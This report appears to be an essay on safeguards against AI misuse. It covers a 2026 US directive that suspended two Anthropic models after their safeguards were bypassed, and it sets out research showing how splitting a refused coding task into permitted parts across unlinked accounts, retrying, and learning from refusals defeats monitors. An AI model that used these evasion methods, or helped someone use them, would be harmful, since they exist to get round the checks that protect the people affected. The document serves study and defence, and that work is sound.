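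After eight years the rule still depended on a description of the software, but it now also relied heavily on whether the use was authorized. The researchers' objection applies equally to Linder and colleagues' proposal that AI safeguards judge the technical content of requests. A reviewer can tell from the content that code attacks a system, but not whether the system's owner asked for the attack.

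### The June 2026 directive

The overlap between attack and defence was also behind US export controls on a particular frontier AI model. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls this the first known US use of such controls. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards on 9 June 2026. On the same day, it released Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model but fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

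Three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter signed by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter barred access by all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Formally, the letter was an "is informed" notice that required a licence for such access. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer in a lawsuit over the directive, says Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

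#### Why the government acted

Anthropic said the letter contained no details of the security concern. Officials gave their reasons through the press. Researchers at Amazon, which is an investor in Anthropic and its main cloud provider, had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, the White House's former chief adviser on AI, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and the company had refused. A senior official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", as quoted in Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

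Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported that the administration had also threatened controls some weeks earlier, after learning that Anthropic had given a foreign organisation access to Mythos. The White House said the organisation had direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. A source close to Anthropic said that the company had withdrawn the access without being threatened, and denied that it had refused to resolve the Amazon matter.

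The two sides disagreed most about how serious the bypass was. Sacks said that it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic first said that the technique had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Its later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), added that in one case the model had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration.

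These tests came from the company with the most to gain from the result, but the government published no evidence against them. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited regulation, quoted a security researcher who had seen the findings and said the Amazon team had asked the questions "normal defenders would ask". If the researcher is right, the dispute was about requests that could be ordinary security work or reconnaissance, depending on who made them.

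#### Whether using a model is an export

According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter relied on a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on § 744.22, the rule on military-intelligence uses.

The directive fit the military-intelligence rule awkwardly, because the rule concerns countries such as China and Russia, while the directive covered foreigners from any country, whether or not they had ties to intelligence services. Mayer Brown, a law firm, thought that the models' reported abilities gave BIS some factual basis for seeing a risk from foreign intelligence services. But it found no precedent for using that risk to justify a licence requirement for every foreign person worldwide.

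It was also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. BIS said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software does not, provided that no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a "release" of technology must reveal something about the technology, and Fable users see only the model's answers, not its weights or code. The government could reply that foreign companies can train their own models on enough of those answers.

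In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) considered another route, which was to treat individual answers as controlled technology if they contain information needed to develop or use controlled items. On that theory, a blanket ban makes sense only if the provider's safeguards can't reliably stop the dangerous answers, and whether they could was in dispute. Rozenshtein judged the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear.

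No court settled any of this. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and dropped the case once access returned. BIS has since written a rule on remote access, but the main controls described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) concern computing power. Since 19 November 2026, advanced chips have needed a licence if they are for data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo.

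#### How it ended

On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved US organisations for the time being.

In between, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Commerce's testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic admitted that the new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Requests blocked on Fable 5 go to an older model, Opus 4.8, so the user may still get an answer.

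In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick recorded Anthropic's promises to work with the government on protocols for current and future models and to report malicious activity. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, who saw the letter for Reuters, reported that Commerce kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

#### Critics and defenders

By 15 June, more than 100 security specialists had signed an open letter against the directive (Ortutay, 2026, *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions*). They argued that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good", and that removing them hurt defenders while Chinese models were only months behind. Four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick for the evidence, the criteria for lifting the controls and an explanation of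 why similar models remained on sale. R Street pointed out that the directive would not have stopped an American from asking the questions and forwarding the answers abroad.

The main argument for the directive is speed. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* describes a reading in which the system worked as designed, because if a bypass might give foreign users dangerous abilities, the cautious course is to stop access first and examine the technical merits afterwards. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that the decision came from an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, not from a phone call by Amazon's chief executive. He also said that "is informed" letters, unlike licence applications, don't need review by other departments.

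The argument for speed is reasonable when a model's abilities are new and officials can't yet tell how bad a bypass is. It is a much weaker defence of an 18-day shutdown, because other available models could apparently do the same things throughout that time. The directive was also very poorly aimed, because it responded to a worry about what some people might do by restricting people by nationality, which Anthropic could not check.

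### An AI provider compared with an exporter

The directive treated an AI provider as an exporter. The comparison is fair in some ways, but a provider makes decisions under quite different conditions from a company that sells lasers.

An exporter of industrial machines can have an employee spend a morning checking an odd order. Anthropic described Fable 5 as a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people, any of whom might make dozens of requests in a day. People can read only a tiny fraction of these requests, so software has to do most of the screening, and its false positives add up. But the volume also lets a provider notice patterns across millions of conversations that no salesperson would see in a few hundred orders.

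Exporters also have more time to decide. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* notes that an expert can take hours to work out whether a piece of technical information needs a licence, and that BIS may take up to 90 days over a licence application. Users expect a model to begin answering within seconds. But a provider can reconsider later, because access to a model is ongoing, whereas the sale of a laser is a single event. If the provider becomes suspicious, it can cut off an account it has already served, though the user keeps the code they have received, which may be enough to finish the project.

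#### Knowing the buyer and checking the story

Exporters usually know more about their buyers than AI providers know about their users. They have a company name, a bank and an address where the goods must arrive. They can ask for a lease or a business registration, and officials can sometimes visit the site and match serial numbers. A consumer account with an AI provider may involve little more than an email address, a payment card and an internet address, which a user can disguise with cheap software. In June, for example, Anthropic could not separate Americans from foreigners.

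The gap is narrower for business customers, who sign contracts and pay invoices, and providers can reduce it further through verified access. Exporters also know less than their paperwork suggests, since the buyers of chips for Russian missiles had addresses and invoices too. However, setting up a fake company costs more than opening an email account, which deters some people.

Documents are harder to rely on in a conversation with a model. The bakery that ordered lasers could send a quote for a ventilation system, and the seller could confirm it with a phone call. A user building the program that finds people in public photographs could upload a letter from a relief organisation, but a language model can write a convincing letter in a moment, and the model reading it generally can't phone the organisation. The provider's staff could call, but the expense would make sense only for a large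 customer, not for one question about a map display.

#### Asking someone else to decide

An exporter with unresolved doubts can apply for a licence, and the government then decides using intelligence the exporter lacks. AI providers have no equivalent for a single request or user. The executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. That may help officials judge the model's abilities, but the provider can't learn from it whether someone who later asks for a face-matching function is looking for earthquake victims.

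This hurts the provider and its honest users, because the provider has to guess in every doubtful case. But it has some intermediate options that a laser company lacks. For example, Fable 5 sends blocked requests to a weaker model, which is a bit like offering the bakery a less powerful laser than the one it ordered. This limits the harm from a wrong guess in either direction, as long as the weaker model can't do the dangerous part.

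#### Penalties

US law gives exporters strong reasons to be careful. A wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison, and civil liability for exporting a controlled item without a required licence is strict, so the government does not have to prove that the seller knew it was breaking the rules. (The catch-all rules are different, because under them the need for a licence usually depends on knowledge in the first place.)

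Just Security argues that the same liability already applies to AI companies when a model gives a foreign user controlled technical information, even if the user tricked the model. The Law Reform Institute asked models from four leading US developers straightforward questions, and all of them produced information that would probably count as controlled military technical data in at least one category. An expert made that judgement, but nobody built the items to check the information.

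This theory rarely applies to the misuse of ordinary code. A web scraper and a map display are not controlled information, so a provider that helps with each of them would usually face no export penalty, whatever the user later did. The provider's larger risks are that its reputation will suffer and, since June, that the government will withdraw its product. These risks encourage companies to block more, because a missed attack may make headlines, while even many false refusals mostly produce complaints. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported experts' fears that developers would remove abilities that defenders rely on. Anthropic's new classifier was a small step towards this.

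#### Other suppliers

A refusal does less good if the buyer can go elsewhere. Cremean notes that, for this reason, export law requires officials who want to control an emerging technology to consider its development abroad, the effect of controls on US development, and whether the controls would limit its spread. Cremean concludes that many controls on AI software would fail this test.

Anyone whom Anthropic or OpenAI refuses to help with ordinary programming can use another company's model or run an open one on a private machine, where nobody monitors it. A maker of unusual industrial equipment, by contrast, may have only two or three competitors, sometimes all in allied countries. AI companies are more like such a maker when the work is something only the most capable models can do. A refusal can then still deny an attacker the gain that Brown and colleagues call misuse uplift.

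#### Seeing the work

R Street argues that export controls need physical checkpoints and that a cloud service has none, with no inventory to count or site to visit. This is right about nationality and shipping, but it overlooks how much more an AI provider can see of a customer's work than a seller of goods can. Once a seller ships lasers, it learns nothing more unless somebody reports back. An AI provider receives each request, along with any attached files and the errors that appear when the code fails. If the customer uses an agent, the provider may be able to watch the program run.

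In the photograph program example, a seller of face-matching software would never find out whose faces the customer compared. But a user who asks a coding model why the matching fails may upload the pictures that caused the problem. If these show people at a protest, with names and home addresses in the next column, the provider has far better evidence of end use than an exporter could get from an order form, and it can stop helping before the program works.

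That advantage depends on what a provider keeps and examines. Export guidance forbids companies from blocking information that would normally reach them. An AI provider that immediately deletes every conversation is in a somewhat similar position, though it may have good privacy reasons for doing so. Anthropic said in its June statement that keeping Fable 5 data for 30 days had real drawbacks with customers but let the company study and counter jailbreaks.

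A careful user can also limit what the provider sees, by testing the matching function on holiday pictures and adding the real ones later.

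## What can be proved about judging requests singly and in groups

If a careful user keeps the photographs that would reveal the misuse on a private machine, the provider sees only ordinary requests. Probability theory limits what the provider can learn from those requests, and researchers have also proved limits for cases where someone combines several answers.

### One request at a time

Take all the requests a coding model receives for one function, such as scoring how alike two faces are, and let p be the share that come from people who will misuse it. Knowing nothing else, the provider should put the odds of misuse at p/(1 − p). A further detail, such as the wording or an attached file, changes those odds only if it is more common or less common among misusers than among legitimate users. If it is L times as likely in a misuser's request as in a legitimate one, Bayes' rule, the standard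 formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives:

odds of misuse = L × p/(1 − p)

Suppose p is 1 in 10,000, an invented figure. At L = 1 the request is no evidence either way, so the odds of misuse stay at 1 to 9,999, and a provider that refuses all such requests turns away 9,999 legitimate ones for each misuse it stops. A detail with L = 10 is a fairly strong clue, but it raises the odds only to about 1 to 1,000, so refusing still blocks about 1,000 legitimate requests for each misuse stopped. For an even chance of being right, the provider would need a clue with an L of about 10,000.

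Refusing makes sense if stopping one misuse prevents more harm than 1,000 false refusals cause. That could easily be true for requests for help with a nerve agent, but it is unlikely for requests to code a map display.

A careless detail, such as a database table named "protesters", would have a high L, but a request for an ordinary function has an L of about 1.

Several requests together can reveal more than any one of them. Suppose everyone who builds the photograph-tracking program for a bad purpose asks for the scraper, the face matcher, the database and the map within a week, and one in 1,000 of the legitimate users who want a face matcher does the same. Each request has an L near 1, but the combination has an L of 1,000. If 1 in 10,000 people who ask for a face matcher are misusers, the odds that someone who asks for all four parts is a misuser are about 1 to 10, and a provider could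 afford to have a person review those accounts. This is the main argument for stateful safeguards, but it works only if the provider can tell that the four requests came from the same user.

### Counting what an attacker learns

*Breach by a Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2025) measures harm over a whole series of answers, because answers that are harmless singly may be harmful together. A *security adversary* tries to make a model produce a particular forbidden output, as in a jailbreak, with no partial success. An *inferential adversary* works out forbidden knowledge from answers that are each permissible. A perfect filter on outputs would stop every security adversary, but an inferential adversary might never trigger it.

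The measure, *impermissible information leakage*, compares the attacker's confidence in the correct answer to a forbidden question before and after the conversations. If confidence goes from a to b, the leakage is b × log(b/a). The logarithm measures how much the confidence grew, and multiplying by b gives more weight to cases where the attacker ends up nearly sure. Using natural logarithms, a rise from 10% to 90% gives a leakage of about 2. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% is also a ninefold increase, but the leakage is only about 0.02 because the attacker still has almost no confidence in the correct answer.

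Glukhov and colleagues tested this on multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and computer security that safety filters had flagged. Small models could send up to six questions to a larger, guarded model. Splitting a flagged question into parts gave the small models more information than a common jailbreaking method did, and it set off the filters less often.

A safeguard meets their standard, which they call *information censorship*, if the expected leakage stays below a set limit whichever k questions the attacker asks. The limit must hold for every attacker whose prior knowledge falls within a defined range. Checking every set of k questions is impractical, so they worked out what a limit on each answer would guarantee. If each answer leaks at most ε, then k answers leak at most k × ε, plus a term for the ways in which the answers depend on one another. In the simplest case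 that term is zero, and a provider that wanted to guarantee a total leakage of at most 1 over 20 answers would have to hold each answer to 0.05. If an attacker can start any number of separate conversations, the guarantee no longer limits the total leakage.

Lower limits on leakage also make the model less useful. One simple safeguard gives the real answer with probability t and otherwise returns an empty reply. This multiplies both the leakage and the model's usefulness by t, assuming that legitimate users get nothing from an empty reply. If the worst answer would leak 2 and the provider wants at most 0.2, then t is 0.1, and the model must refuse nine requests in ten at random.

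Cleverer safeguards can do better than random refusal, but Glukhov and colleagues proved a limit for them too. Roughly, if a legitimate user and an attacker want the same knowledge, the legitimate user can learn little more than ε. If they want largely unrelated knowledge, the theorem barely restricts what the legitimate user can learn. The photograph program is close to the worst case, because the relief organisation and the security service want the same working code.

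The framework draws on privacy research. Data holders used to remove names from databases to protect the people in them, but others could still identify those people by combining the remaining details. Researchers then developed *differential privacy*, which adds controlled noise to results so that no one person's data affects them much. The comparison explains well why judging answers one by one fails. It is less helpful for finding a remedy, because a small error that leaves an average useful may stop a function from running.

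The leakage from an open-ended coding request would also be very hard to calculate, since it depends on what the attacker already knows. And combining a scraper with a map display may produce a program that somebody could misuse without revealing any forbidden knowledge. The framework is therefore more convincing as a proof that safety and usefulness conflict than as a design for a safeguard.

### Two worlds with the same records

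A service could try to identify who will combine its answers instead of limiting what each answer reveals. Sun and colleagues proved in August 2026 a limit on how well this can work when attackers use identities that the service cannot link.

The argument depends on distinguishing two ways of grouping requests. A *linkable group* is a set of requests that the service can connect to each other, for instance because they come from one account. An *access coalition* is a person or team that can combine the answers. An attacker with four unconnected accounts is one access coalition but appears to the service as four linkable groups.

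Suppose a service receives requests for the four parts of the photograph program from four accounts with no visible link between them. In one case, a single person controls all the accounts and assembles the program on a private machine. In another, a price-comparison site wants the scraper, a photo-album company wants the face matcher, a school wants the database and a delivery firm wants the map. The wording, accounts, order and timing of the requests are the same in both cases.

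The proof compares a monitor's decisions in the two worlds, one request at a time. The first request is identical in both, so the monitor makes the same decision. (If it makes random choices, assume it draws the same random numbers in both worlds.) The record before the second request is therefore also identical, so the second decision is the same, and so on to the last request. A monitor that allows all four requests has helped an attacker in one world and four honest customers in the other, and the provider can't tell which from its records.

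Further analysis of the same records does not help a provider tell the two worlds apart. The provider computes any draft answers, summaries, suspicion scores or readings of the model's internal activity from the requests, so these are also the same in both worlds. Replacing the monitor with a far more capable model would not change this.

This part of the proof shows that a provider can't be certain whether a set of requests comes from an attacker, but it can still make useful guesses. Two worlds with identical records may not be equally common, and a provider with good reason to think that attackers were behind half of all such sets of requests would be right to block them. To work out the downside of blocking, Sun and colleagues add a stronger assumption, that the attacker's request is equally likely to be any of the requests for the same function, which means setting L to 1 in Bayes' rule.

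### What protection costs when nobody retries

An attacker needs every part of the program, so a defender has to block only one, ideally the one that the fewest legitimate users want. Suppose that for each attack, 50 legitimate users want the scraper, 40 the map, 30 the database and 20 the face matcher. Always blocking the face matcher stops the attack and refuses 20 legitimate users. The defender could also toss a coin at the start and block the face matcher only on heads, which would refuse 10 legitimate users on average and let the attack succeed half the time.

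Sun and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, no monitor can beat this trade-off, even one that has unlimited computing power and knows which function each request is for. If a defender blocks B legitimate requests on average, and would have to block D of them to stop every attack, the lowest achievable rate of successful attacks is 1 − B/D.

A monitor can stop attacks while refusing far fewer legitimate requests if accounts carry information about who is asking. If the legitimate users of a function keep returning through accounts that the service recognises, while the attacker uses new ones, the monitor can allow the familiar accounts and block the unfamiliar ones. In the researchers' data, a rule of this kind stopped every attack while refusing about 0.80% of the legitimate requests for the same functions. When the same requests were grouped so that legitimate users also arrived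 through new accounts, stopping every attack meant refusing 17.54% of the legitimate requests.

The researchers also tried random groupings between these extremes. When refusals were limited to 1%, a rule that treated newcomers as suspect still let about 80% of attacks succeed in the median case.

A provider that sells mainly to established companies is probably closer to the favourable case than one that runs a free chatbot. But even there, the rule disadvantages students and new companies, who have no history to show. It also fails if attackers can get old accounts.

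### Trying again after a block

Retries remove most of the benefit of recognisable groups, and few people give up after one refusal. In the favourable case, with refusals again limited to 1% of the matching legitimate requests, no attack succeeded when each person had one attempt at each function. With two attempts, 37% of attacks succeeded, and with sixteen, 92% did.

Part of this increase comes from how the researchers count refusals. To stop an attacker who tries sixteen times, a monitor has to block the same function sixteen times, and it has to do the same to equally persistent legitimate users, each of whom adds sixteen refusals to the count. Sun and colleagues also give a formula in which a legitimate user who never gets the function counts only once, however many times they try. A provider could therefore withstand retries if it recognised the function every time and accepted that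 the same legitimate users would stay blocked.

Real monitors are less consistent, so an attacker can benefit from retrying. Suppose each of the four parts has a 20% chance of getting through on any attempt, independently of earlier attempts. An attacker who tries each part once gets all four less than 0.2% of the time. With ten attempts at each, the chance is about 63%, and with twenty it is about 95%.

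Attackers can also learn from refusals. In simulations, an attacker that used a fixed approach had a median success rate of 47.2%, while one that learned only from which of its requests had passed reached 99.4%. The provider gets no comparable feedback, because blocking a request does not reveal whether the sender was an attacker or an honest customer.

### The test on 91 programming tasks

Sun and colleagues tested the theory on synthetic programming tasks, each with a stated unauthorised purpose. They ran the tasks only in a closed test environment. The attacker was a smaller model with its refusals removed. They kept a task only if it met their three conditions for a decomposition attack and the resulting code passed automated tests, part by part and as a whole.

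They then used models to write legitimate requests for the same functions in other settings, and kept the ones whose answers passed the same tests. The main set has 91 tasks, which together need 365 operations (single pieces of functionality), and 11,393 matched benign requests. The final test used 720,000 requests from real chatbot logs as unrelated traffic.

The researchers compared ten policies. One had no defence. Eight were monitors that a provider could build, ranging from a simple word-based classifier to systems that cluster related requests or keep a running summary of them. The tenth used the researchers' exact list of which request supplied which operation, which no real provider would have. To be acceptable, a policy could refuse at most 1% of the matched benign requests and 0.5% of the unrelated ones.

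None of the ten stopped the attacks within both caps. In the main evaluation, on 21 of the tasks, the best acceptable monitor let 97.6% of attacks succeed. The policy with the exact list stopped every attack when it kept one tally across all traffic, but it then refused 22% of the matched requests. When it kept a separate tally for each linkable group, attackers who used new identities always succeeded. On 11 task families not used to tune the monitors, the acceptable policies let at least 99% of attacks succeed on the first attempt and all of them by the second.

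For comparison, the researchers worked out that a policy based on knowing who would combine the answers would stop every attack and refuse no legitimate request. Recognising functions perfectly, without that knowledge, could not achieve the same result.

The eight monitors' scores are weaker evidence than the proof. Four of the monitors relied on a judge model with 2 billion parameters, which is tiny by the standards of a large provider. The researchers also rotated which of the matched requests counted as the attacker's, so that the wording could not reveal the attacker. This tests the mathematics fairly, but it cannot show whether real attackers write like everyone else. And because models wrote the matched requests, the number of them does not indicate how many people want these functions.

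That number matters a great deal. On the unfamiliar tasks, with only one matched benign request for each of the attacker's, one monitor held the attack success rate to about 40% on the first attempt, but the rate rose to 84% by the fifth.

The refusal rate also depends on whether a provider measures it among the people who want a particular function or among all its users. In one version of the test, matched requests made up only 0.061% of legitimate traffic. Sun and colleagues calculate that, at that share, the policy with the exact list and a single tally would refuse about 155 in every million legitimate requests, even though it would turn away a quarter of the people who wanted those functions. A provider might accept this for an obscure function that is useful in malware, but hardly for web scraping, which a great many customers want. The result is therefore most discouraging where software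 is built from very common functions.

### How far the assumptions hold

The proof assumes that the attacker can split the task cleanly, which is often impossible. The researchers screened 491 tasks, and only 262 met all their conditions. The others failed because some of the code, or the assembled program, did not work. The researchers used one model and one plan for each task, so a better model or a more patient attacker would probably succeed on more of them. Glukhov and colleagues also saw splitting fail, sometimes because a part made no sense without the rest and sometimes because the attacker wanted a single fact that could not be divided.

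Even when an attack is successfully split into parts, the parts can show signs that they belong together. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, found that parts of the same attack were often similar enough for software to group them across accounts, although this worked less well as ordinary traffic grew.

*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported a monitor that used no account information and still caught more than 76% of split malicious tasks, with a false positive rate below 0.2%. This earlier result seems to contradict the August proof, from a project also led by Bowen Sun, but the results differ mainly because the legitimate traffic was different. The TwinGate test used general collections of harmless requests, while in the August test legitimate users asked for the same functions as the attackers. In the August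 test, an adapted version of TwinGate blocked nothing within the two caps. A technical limit meant that it at first read less than 5% of each request, but fixing this did not change the outcome. Such a monitor may well catch attacks whose parts are a little unusual, but neither paper measures how common those are among real attacks.

The assumption about identities is that new ones are cheap and that the service cannot link them. The first part is fairly realistic. University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reports what vendors charge to get a fake account past text-message verification. Over the year to July 2025, the average price was $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $4.93 in Japan. At the US price, four accounts for the four parts of the photograph program would cost about a dollar. These figures come from social media and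 commercial platforms, and an AI provider that also requires a payment card would be more expensive to deceive. The purchases are also unreliable. When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, one large vendor's service worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%.

Keeping the accounts unlinked is harder, at least for a large operation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three Chinese AI companies that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities by training their own models on its answers. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned. Anthropic still connected the accounts to particular companies, using internet addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other firms. Shared payment methods and coordinated timing also exposed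 some of the accounts.

These companies exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude, which left far more evidence than someone who needs four functions would leave. The case also covers only campaigns that Anthropic detected, so we can't tell from it how many others went undetected.

Finally, the proof covers only what a service can compute from requests and its own records of who sent them. Sun and colleagues list several kinds of evidence that fall outside it:

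- reliable links between accounts, from identity checks, payments or an established reputation
- credentials that prove something about a user without revealing who the user is
- trusted records of where the answers went, how the code ran or what happened afterwards

A provider can also limit the number of attempts, make new identities harder to obtain, or have the code run only in a restricted environment that it controls, instead of looking for more evidence.

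Sun and colleagues also assume that no legitimate user ever collects all the parts of a protected task. This assumption is reasonable for ransomware but not for the photograph program, since a relief organisation needs all four parts. Even a policy based on who was combining the answers would therefore refuse some legitimate users.

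## Experiments that split a refused task into permitted parts

Proofs can show that splitting a task may defeat a safeguard, but only experiments on models can measure how often it does. Most published figures on coding models and misuse come from refusal benchmarks, a simpler kind of test in which researchers send a model a fixed set of harmful requests, one at a time, and count how many it refuses.

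### What a refusal score measures

*Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026) reviews 13 public collections of requests for malicious code, released between 2023 and 2025. The collections range from 100 to 12,662 prompts. Some teams wrote their prompts by hand, others had language models generate them, and one worked mainly from malicious programs it found on GitHub. Their scoring methods included running the resulting code and asking another model to judge it. None of the teams reported a standard measure of how well independent raters agreed on what counted as a refusal.

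A model's refusal score depends a good deal on the collection of requests used to test it. In RMCBench, 11 models refused on average 40% of requests to write malicious code from a description, but only 12% of requests that started from existing code. Comparing two models' scores therefore means very little if they were tested on different collections.

For *Code as a Weapon* (Young and Moody, 2026), the same two researchers sorted 6,675 prompts from eight of the collections into requests for working software, such as a program that records keystrokes, and requests for knowledge, such as an explanation of how these programs work. Five language models labelled each prompt, and at least four of them agreed on 95% of the prompts. This gave 4,748 requests for code and 1,923 for knowledge. An earlier panel of five different models had given the same label to 94% of the prompts that both panels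 classified, so the distinction seems stable, although no human checked it on this scale. The distinction matters because models refuse the two kinds of request at different rates. In unpublished tests that Young and Moody mention, the gap ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points across 13 coding models.

Nearly all the prompts are requests that a model should refuse, so even with better labels, these scores would not measure how models handle split tasks. A model that refused all 4,748 requests for malicious code could still write every part of the program that finds people in public photographs.

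Only one of the 13 collections, MOCHA, spreads harmful coding tasks over several turns of a conversation. In tests of 20 models, refusal rates fell by as much as 54 percentage points on the split version. Because all the parts are in one conversation, a more attentive model could still put them together. An attacker can prevent this by opening a new conversation for each part.

### Combining two models that are safe on their own

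Jones and colleagues, who presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025, were among the first to measure what an attacker gains from splitting a task. Their main coding experiment concerned sabotage, where someone wants a working program with a deliberate security flaw, perhaps to slip it into an open-source project. They used 100 programming questions with three possible flaws each, for 300 tests. An attempt succeeded only if the code did its job and contained the flaw.

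Claude 3 Opus, the strongest model with safeguards in the experiment, never succeeded alone because it nearly always refused. Llama 2 70B, an open model, usually tried but succeeded only 2% of the time. When Opus did the difficult, harmless part of the work and Llama did the rest, the success rate was 43%. As a check, Jones and colleagues had each model do both parts itself. Llama then reached 3.3% and Opus stayed at zero, so the gain came from combining the models, not just from dividing the task.

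The 43% result is also the largest gain reported. Mistral 7B, a smaller open model, reached 50% with help from Opus but already scored 24% alone. Mixtral, another open model, rose only from 25% to 31%. How much a guarded model adds depends heavily on which model the attacker already has.

In this experiment, Claude 3 Opus wrote the questions and the list of flaws, and GPT-4 graded the answers by reading them. Nobody confirmed that the code ran or that an attacker could exploit it. The jump from 2% to 43% is probably too large to be a grading error, but the exact figure is less certain.

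### Choosing tasks on which splitting could matter

*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) raised a more basic problem with earlier experiments. An attacker has no reason to split a harmful question if a strong model will answer it directly, or to involve the strong model if a weak, unrestricted one can answer it. A useful test therefore needs tasks that are too hard for the weak model and that the strong model can do but refuses. If the strong model couldn't do them, its refusals would make no difference.

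Popular benchmarks did not meet these conditions. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, could already solve more than 90% of the tasks in HarmBench, a common collection of harmful requests. WMDP is a multiple-choice test on hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security, and two versions of Claude Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of its questions without refusing.

Brown and colleagues therefore built their own questions in four steps:

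1. GPT-4.1 rewrote WMDP's biology questions to make them harder and more harmful.
2. Several strong models without refusal training answered each question, and the researchers kept those on which all the models agreed.
3. The researchers then kept only the questions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused.
4. Finally, they kept only the questions that two weaker models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mixtral-8x22B, got wrong in at least four runs out of five.

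Filtering reduced 4,800 candidate questions to 50, about 1%. An appendix describes three rounds with 7,500 candidates in total, which would make the share smaller. The remaining questions seem to be hard. Across ten models, scores on them correlated at 0.94 with general ability in biology, compared with 0.11 for the original WMDP questions. But they were chosen as the cases in which a strong model's refusal matters most, so they are a poor guide to harmful questions in general.

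### How much the strong model adds

GPT-5 answered 1.3% of the questions correctly when the researchers asked them directly. When they split the questions into parts for GPT-5 and had Qwen2.5-7B combine its answers, the two models got about half right. OpenAI's o3-mini, which rarely refused, scored about the same either way.

The questions are multiple-choice with four options, so guessing scores about 25%. GPT-5 scored only 1.3% because a refusal counts as a wrong answer, so the rise to about 50% includes points that an attacker could get by guessing. Misuse uplift removes those points by subtracting the score that the weak model gets alone.

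Qwen2.5-7B scored between 28% and 33% when it did all the steps itself. Against a baseline of 30%, the uplift from GPT-5 is about 20 percentage points (50 − 30), while the uplift from o3-mini, which reached about 81% with split questions, is about 50 points. o3-mini was therefore much more useful to an attacker than GPT-5. Splitting barely changed o3-mini's score because it had few refusals to get around.

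The uplift also depends on the attacker's own model. The researchers repeated the test with larger open models as the attacker's model and GPT-5 as the guarded one:

| Attacker's model | Alone | With GPT-5 | Uplift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 34% | 71% | 37 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68% | 78% | 10 |
| Qwen3-235B | 73% | 73% | 0 |

The figure for Llama probably overstates what GPT-5 contributes. Llama scored badly alone partly because it refused some questions, and an attacker can remove refusals from an open model with modest extra training. Qwen3-235B gained nothing from GPT-5, though it gained 12 points from Gemini 2.5. As open models improve, the uplift from guarded models on a fixed set of tasks will tend to shrink even if safeguards don't improve, because attackers will need less help.

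Brown and colleagues checked whether splitting had also helped by encouraging the models to work in smaller steps. When they split ordinary WMDP questions, which strong models answer without refusing, the scores fell. Splitting is therefore worthwhile mainly when the strong model would otherwise refuse.

Splitting the task did not always work better than a jailbreak. When both were limited to 12 calls to the strong model, splitting got 69% of the answers from OpenAI's o3, and the best jailbreak got 57%. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best jailbreak got 67% and splitting got 66%.

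### The cybersecurity questions and the limits of the test

The researchers also made 15 cybersecurity questions, the part of the benchmark closest to coding. Splitting gave a smaller uplift on these, partly because models refused far fewer of them when asked directly, which left less for splitting to add. With only 15 questions, the result is weak evidence in either direction.

Even the biology results are imprecise, because a score near 50% on 50 questions has a margin of error of about 14 points. The tested models date from 2024 and 2025, and the benchmark does not include safeguards that developers have since added, such as monitoring across accounts.

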